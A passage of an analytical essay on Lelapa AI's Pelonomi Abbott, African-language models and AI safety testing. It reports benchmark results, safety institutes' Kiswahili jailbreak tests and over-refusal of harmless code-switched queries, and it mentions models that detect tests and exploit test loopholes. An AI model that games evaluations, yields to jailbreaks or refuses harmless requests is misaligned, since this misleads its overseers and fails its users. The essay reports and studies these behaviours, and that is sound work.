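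| Judging whether one sentence follows from another, AfriXNLI (F1) | 33.5 | 41.5 (BLOOMZ-7B) | 6th |

Abbott's own model, InkubaLM, has the same problem as the imaginary call centre. Its two second places are respectable for the smallest model in the test, but each depends on a single language. It was the best of the seven models at judging sentiment in Swahili, with 42.5, and the worst in Hausa, with 22.3. In translation, it scored 21 for isiZulu and 7 or less for the other four languages. Without isiZulu, it would fall from second to fourth in translation, if the published scores are right. Two of its rivals have identical scores in four languages, which looks like a copying error.

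InkubaLM did little better than chance on the last two tasks. AfriMMLU questions have four possible answers and AfriXNLI questions have three, so guessing would score about 25 and 33. Tonja and colleagues praise the model's consistency across languages, but guessing would also produce consistent scores. Outside researchers found similar results in *Lugha-Llama* (2025), where InkubaLM averaged 32.9 on AfriXNLI and 1.7 on AfriQA, a question-answering test. Lelapa AI has said on its website that InkubaLM beat Llama 3-8B on AfriXNLI, but the company's own paper gives InkubaLM 33.5 and Llama 3-8B 37.7.

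Abbott was more careful in London, where she said only that InkubaLM did comparatively well on some tasks. She could also fairly object that nobody should use it without further training, because it is meant for developers to adapt. But then the relevant evidence is how well the adapted model works for particular users, and the paper doesn't test that. Tonja and colleagues tell users to do their own safety testing, but a small clinic or school may be unable to.

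In April 2025, Abbott also claimed more broadly that making models bigger no longer necessarily brings large gains. Her evidence was a chart of small models catching up with larger ones on MMLU, a set of exam questions in English. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a Masakhane study, gives scores for 14 African languages on seven tasks. Google's Gemma 2 averaged 39.6 with 9 billion parameters and 43.5 with 27 billion, so tripling its size added only about four points. Gemma 3, also with 27 billion, scored 52.6. Better training evidently helped more than size, which is consistent with Abbott's claim.

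Other results in the same comparison are less favorable to small models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored highest, with 67.0, while Lugha-Llama, an 8-billion-parameter model adapted for African languages, came last with 21.0. A Llama 4 model listed at 405 billion parameters did worse than Gemma 3, but it also scored only 25 for reading comprehension in English, so something probably went wrong with the test.

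The top models have kept improving since Abbott spoke, as GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-4o in AfriScience-MT shows. It would therefore be wrong to read Abbott's remark as saying that the largest developers were running out of gains. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale.

Her case is stronger on cost and offline use. At the usual 32 bits per parameter, InkubaLM takes up about 1.7 gigabytes. Quantization, which stores each number less precisely, would cut that to about 0.4 gigabytes at 8 bits, small enough for a cheap phone. An 8-billion-parameter model would need 8 gigabytes at the same precision. Lelapa AI reported in June 2025 that competition entrants had made InkubaLM 75% smaller without losing performance, although its performance on some tasks was already poor. When Mzekandaba interviewed her in September 2026,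 Moiloa still described smaller, data-efficient models as part of the company's work.

A small model also gives its owner more control, since the data can stay on the device and no foreign supplier can raise the price or withdraw the service. But it does not make the owner independent. Lelapa trained InkubaLM in a Google data centre in Asia, using computing credits from Microsoft. Another technique Abbott recommends, distillation, trains a small model to imitate a large one, which someone must build first. If the large model is bad at isiZulu, the small one probably will be too.

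### Harms that nobody has reported

Work on a machine-learning bug begins with a complaint, but some of the worst failures produce none. A mother who gets false reassurance from a chatbot may never connect it with what happens later. People who can't make a service understand them often just stop using it. Abbott's formula for ranking bugs misses these failures because it gives a problem with no known victims a score of zero.

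Abbott also recommends checks that don't depend on complaints. In 2019 she told developers to ask before release whether a model would harm users, and to test for known biases, spelling errors and malicious inputs. These checks are useful, but they catch only problems the developers think of.

Shared benchmarks reflect other people's ideas of what might go wrong. The *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, which the mobile operators' association GSMA produced with the data-science platform Zindi, has 4,216 tests. The largest categories are harmful instructions (14.5%), illegal activity (13%), misinformation (9.3%) and cybersecurity (9.3%). A call centre's customers would be unlikely to report most of these problems.

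Some languages and topics have few tests, though. Swahili and Hausa make up 55% of the tests, and eight languages make up 95%. IsiZulu makes up 6.4%, and 7.7% of the tests cover unsafe medical advice. If the medical tests are divided among languages in the same proportions as the rest, only about 21 are in isiZulu.

Other benchmarks have bigger gaps. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them for safety. Developers often translate English prompts, as the makers of UbuntuGuard did, and so miss harms that English speakers wouldn't think of. Eighteen of the 27 safety benchmarks make no allowance for dialect or code-switching (mixing languages in conversation). Only five systematically measure how often a system rejects harmless requests. In one experiment Mustafa and Wu cite, safety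 filters blocked 97.9% of harmless code-switched queries. Filters could also block harmless requests from Johannesburg callers who mix isiZulu and English, and no test of standard isiZulu would reveal the problem.

The count of 18 is approximate. One author scored all the benchmarks, and when the other re-scored a third of them, their scores matched only 51% of the time. Dialect was among the categories where they agreed least, although they later tightened the definitions and revised the scores.

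Mustafa and Wu also found some support for Abbott's view that careful work can make up for a shortage of data. In a hate-speech competition, the best system for Bodo, a small language of India, scored 0.85, against 0.81 for English. The people who labelled the Bodo texts agreed with one another much more often than those who labelled the English ones. But the Bodo texts were also easier, so better labelling can't fully explain the higher score.

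Neither approach is close to covering Africa's 2,000 or more languages. Azime and colleagues judge 15 to be fully ready for AI safety benchmarks, 10 mostly ready and 33 emerging, while the rest still need basic resources. Their criteria include how well models already translate a language and whether a country where people speak it has a national AI policy. This is a sensible way to choose where to start, but it means the languages that models handle best get safety tests first. Even a broad benchmark like *AfroBench* (2023), which covers 64 languages, has a hate-speech test for only 15.

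Money may be less of an obstacle than it seems. If each of 2,000 languages needed tests for ten tasks, with 200 items per task and five minutes' work on each item, the total would be roughly $6 million to $18 million at the $19 to $54 an hour that one project in Mustafa and Wu's review paid its translators. A large AI company could afford that, though it is far more than a start-up like Lelapa could spend.

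Finding the people would be harder. AfriHate, a hate-speech benchmark for 15 African languages, took more than 20 institutions to build. Many languages have little written text, and 34 of the 37 benchmarks test only text, whereas Lelapa works mainly on speech. Abbott plans to solve particular problems first and perhaps build up to something more general "one day". Her method can't be used in a language until someone has paid for a first system to test.

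## How do Abbott's views compare with mainstream AI safety?

Abbott worries mainly about AI that fails the people it is supposed to serve. Researchers in mainstream AI safety (the work of leading AI companies, government AI safety institutes and their allies) worry more about AI that is very useful to criminals or that escapes human control.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out the mainstream priorities most fully. More than 100 experts contributed to this review of the evidence, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments. The report sorts the risks into three groups. Malicious use includes scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include false or misleading answers and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Systemic risks, such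 as lost jobs and people's growing dependence on AI, come from its widespread use.

Biological weapons have become a particular concern. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international group of experts who warned in April 2026 that AI was reducing the expertise an attacker needs.

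The 2026 review is narrower than the previous one. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and pointed to a United Nations scientific panel as one of the bodies that would cover the broader issues. Abbott talks about many of the topics they dropped.

Companies write Frontier AI Safety Frameworks to explain how they will manage risks as their models become more capable. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated one in 2025, though most such efforts are still voluntary. Testing models before release has also become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

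| | Abbott | Mainstream AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms come first | Services people can't use, data extraction, loss of cultural variety | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control |
| Who is harmed | Mostly speakers of languages that companies neglect | Potentially anyone, including people who never use AI |
| What is tested | A system's work on a named task for named users | Dangerous abilities, and whether safeguards hold |
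| What counts as a remedy | Paid data creation, small models, openness about how models are made | Tests before release, layered safeguards, incident reporting, preparation for failures |

The two sides are closer than the table suggests. Bengio and colleagues also cover unreliable answers, and they warn that tests before release poorly predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Abbott made a similar complaint in London about "arbitrary benchmarks". Both sides also want developers to disclose more about their models.

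Their remedies could conflict over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Abbott relies on such models because a small company can adapt them and put them on a phone. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this benefit, but warn that a developer can't recall a model after releasing it and that users can remove its safeguards. InkubaLM, Lelapa's small model, is too weak for these risks to matter much. The conflict would become serious if governments restricted the release of large models, since Abbott's team would then have fewer to distil into small ones.

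Abbott doesn't mention human extinction or loss of control in her London talk or in her interview with Pop. The talk and interview were about building language tools, so this omission isn't evidence of her views on either risk.

### "General for whom?"

Several AI companies aim to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually understood as a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Abbott told Pop that when others discuss AGI, she sometimes asks, "What is general? General for whom?"

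This is a fair objection to the term "artificial general intelligence". A system that can do an accountant's job in English but garbles isiZulu is general only if its performance in isiZulu doesn't count. Forecasts of what AGI will do for everyone raise the same question of whether they include people who speak languages like isiZulu.

This argument is a weaker answer to warnings about danger. An AI system that can't process any language spoken by a Johannesburg hospital's patients could still break into the hospital's computers, so it could harm isiZulu speakers even if it were useless to them.

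In London, Abbott made a related claim about culture, calling AI an "average machine" that represents a "hegemonic view", meaning the view of the dominant group. Models learn from text that is mostly in English and, she said, mostly written by white American men, so their answers average those writers' views. Developers can adjust the answers, but she thinks the dominant view remains.

She values linguistic variety because she thinks each language carries its own way of thinking. One of her examples was how South Africans talk about time. "Now" means now, "now-now" means in perhaps five to fifteen minutes, and "just now" could mean anything up to four hours. These expressions do show a cultural difference, but all three are English. A model could therefore be fluent in a language and still lack knowledge of its speakers' culture, so improving a model's isiZulu would not be enough to make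 its advice fit South African life.

Some evidence suggests that language models lean Western. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which models' answers to psychological tasks most resembled those of people in rich, educated Western democracies. It also cites a 2024 study by Tao and others, which found that the answers of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo expressed far more secular values than those of its predecessor, GPT-3. Tao and others attributed the change to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce more of the kind of answers that human judges prefer.

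That finding supports Abbott's conclusion but doesn't fully fit her explanation. If the models only averaged the internet, human feedback would not have moved them so far. Some of the lean comes from the people who judge the models' answers and the companies that instruct those judges. The study also tested old models, so it can't show how strong the lean is in the models of late 2026.

Abungu and colleagues doubt that training on local data can do much about it, because they think the model's basic values are already fixed. But the study they cite suggests that human feedback can make a model more secular, so feedback from other people could presumably move it in another direction. That would suit Abbott, whose company already pays native speakers to judge its models' output.

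### Safety testing in Kiswahili

Safety researchers have neglected most languages too. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that researchers paid much more attention to English than to other languages, and that the gap was growing. Even languages with plenty of data got little attention. Researchers seldom studied a language other than English on its own, and those who worked on English often didn't clearly document which language they had studied. The review covered papers from the main language-technology conferences, so its figures don't include the tests that companies run privately.

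Researchers have since built more multilingual safety tests, but these mostly check whether a model refuses a harmful request. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that they miss conversations in which a model goes along with a user's dangerous assumption. For example, a test that only counts refusals would not catch a chatbot agreeing with a pregnant woman that her swollen legs are nothing to worry about.

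The main official attempt to close the gap is a joint test that government AI safety institutes ran in the period up to February 2025. Institutes from Singapore, Kenya, Japan and elsewhere tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Kiswahili (Swahili) (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*).

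They used about 700 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. The institutes translated the prompts from English, partly by machine, and native speakers checked them. Singapore ran the models in all ten languages. A third model judged whether each answer was relevant and avoided helping with harm, and people at the institutes checked its judgements.

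On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Vij and colleagues don't reveal which model was which. Every language came within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English, a much narrower gap than Oppong and colleagues found when they looked for refusals inside smaller models. The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts, and in Kiswahili, Japanese and Korean, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. The two models also differed by up to 31 percentage points on some kinds of harm in Kiswahili, so a Kenyan company's choice of model could matter a great deal.

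English did not always score highest. On privacy, it was about 8 points behind the best language for one model and 14 points behind for the other.

The Kenyan institute's account of the Kiswahili answers is more informative than the averages. Some answers mixed Kiswahili with English, repeated the prompt or replied to a different question. Others gave some steps for an illegal act before stating that it was illegal. In one case, a model revealed a secret word while stating that it would not. The AI judge also made mistakes, such as recording an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a non-refusal.

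One result complicates Abbott's picture of an average machine. The models tended to avoid blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where people would consider them impolite, so at least the politeness of their responses varied with the language.

The results are only indicative, because the institutes used one run per language, few human checkers and two models that are now old. Some prompts were also a poor fit for some of the languages. Telugu speakers, for instance, had to assess an answer about whether a man in Yokohama was someone's father. Abbott would have started with questions that Kiswahili speakers actually ask. All five categories were about misuse or privacy, so the test could not show whether someone with an ordinary medical question would get good advice.

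Kenya also had little control over the test. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined who designed and ran three joint tests and twelve African evaluation projects in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*. In the multilingual test, Kenyan staff judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis, while Singapore built the scoring tools and ran the models. In a later test of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, Kenyans wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is still no record that they ran any models. The automatic judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

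Adan and colleagues call this "extractive collaboration", which is close to Abbott's complaint about data extraction. The label is harsh, since Kenyan staff co-authored both reports and may have agreed to the division of work. There is no record of Canada, a rich country, running models in the tests either. But if Kenya can't repeat a test when a new model comes out, it depends on other governments to find out whether that model is safe in Kiswahili. Lelapa did better in the same analysis. It designed and ran its own evaluation of InkubaLM, though it depended on free computing from Microsoft.

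### African arguments about severe risks

Many African researchers want a definition of AI safety that includes both lists of harms. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* describes a 2025 webinar where speakers discussed a definition from the Global Center on AI Governance. The definition covers security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical and existential risks, but only from "highly advanced AI systems", so it might not cover a simple translation app that gets a dose wrong.

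Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa told the webinar that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some", which is close to Abbott's question about AGI. He called for an African AI safety institute, more openness, and attention to labour markets and dependence on foreign data. Another speaker, Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI, said he had prompted an AI agent without safeguards to design toxic substances. He warned that the world might not get a chance to act after the first serious misuse. Designing a toxin on a computer is easier than making one, but companies added safeguards in 2025 because of the same concern.

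Abungu and colleagues go further and argue that poorer countries have more reason than rich ones to worry about highly capable AI, meaning systems that match or beat people at economically valuable work. They expect such systems to worsen existing weaknesses. Countries that compete through cheap labour could lose exports, and those with frequent armed conflict could see deadlier weapons. Governments in countries with weak courts could use AI to watch and silence opponents. The authors also fear mass manipulation and the further subordination of local cultures. If AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend, they fear mass death or even extinction.

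Abungu and colleagues argue that such systems could reach poor countries despite their cost, because foreign powers already supply drones to armed groups and prices fall. Their argument that people in poorer countries will be easier to manipulate is weaker. It rests partly on lower literacy and on surveys in which people there express more trust in AI, but that trust may simply reflect what they hope to gain from it.

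Abungu and colleagues disagree most with Abbott about what to do. When someone in London asked her how to get more companies to create data instead of extracting it, Abbott suggested policy and advocacy. She admitted that she didn't know how to fight companies with lawyers behind them, but proposed building small models "that work for us" and relying less on the big ones. Abungu and colleagues think any domestic measures will have limited effect, because the systems run in other countries and people can get around national blocks. They want poorer countries to form coalitions and press AI companies and Western governments while the technology is still in development. A country could reasonably want both, since small local models would do nothing to stop a cyberattack or a new pathogen, and a diplomatic coalition wouldn't provide tools such as call transcription in Sesotho.

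Whether attention to severe risks crowds out attention to local harms depends on who controls the agenda and the money. South Centre's policy brief *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) complains that a series of high-profile AI events has led to a governance system that marginalises many developing countries' priorities. The narrower scope of the 2026 safety review is a small example of how this can happen, even though its authors expected others to cover what they left out.

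Testing models in African languages can serve both purposes. If a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon in English but explains it in Kiswahili, anyone with a translation app can get the instructions, wherever they live. Even governments that care only about weapons therefore have a reason to pay for this testing. The native speakers who do it could use the same equipment to check medical advice, but only if somebody asks them to. A programme concerned only with weapons could stop once the model reliably refused in Kiswahili, even if its other answers in that language were still bad.

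### Call-centre jobs

The two sets of concerns are hard to separate when it comes to jobs. In April 2024 Abbott told TechCentral that AI capable of replacing people was still "a long way off". Call centres already used tools like Lelapa's, and she advised companies considering them to think about how AI could help their staff rather than replace them. Later that year, Abungu and colleagues listed telemarketing among the jobs most at risk, because companies that had moved this work to poorer countries might automate it and bring it home.

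Evidence published by late 2025 doesn't settle the matter. Bengio and colleagues report no effect of AI on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Some economists expect new jobs to make up for those lost, while others think widespread automation could cut employment and wages considerably.

Figures for overall employment could hide losses in a single industry such as call centres. Bengio and colleagues also estimate that in much of Africa, fewer than one person in ten uses AI. Such low use gives little protection to Africans who answer calls for foreign companies, because those companies can automate the work whether or not anyone around the workers uses AI.

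Abbott's remark is consistent with the lack of any overall effect so far, but it was too reassuring. A chatbot that handles only the easy calls can still lead a company to hire fewer agents, even if it can't do any agent's whole job.

Abbott's own work could add to the pressure on call-centre agents. An agent who takes calls in isiZulu probably has some protection that an English-speaking colleague lacks, because AI is worse at isiZulu. As Lelapa and its competitors improve their tools, callers should get better service and that protection will shrink. Abbott wants AI to help these agents, but the companies that buy the tools will decide whether to keep the agents.
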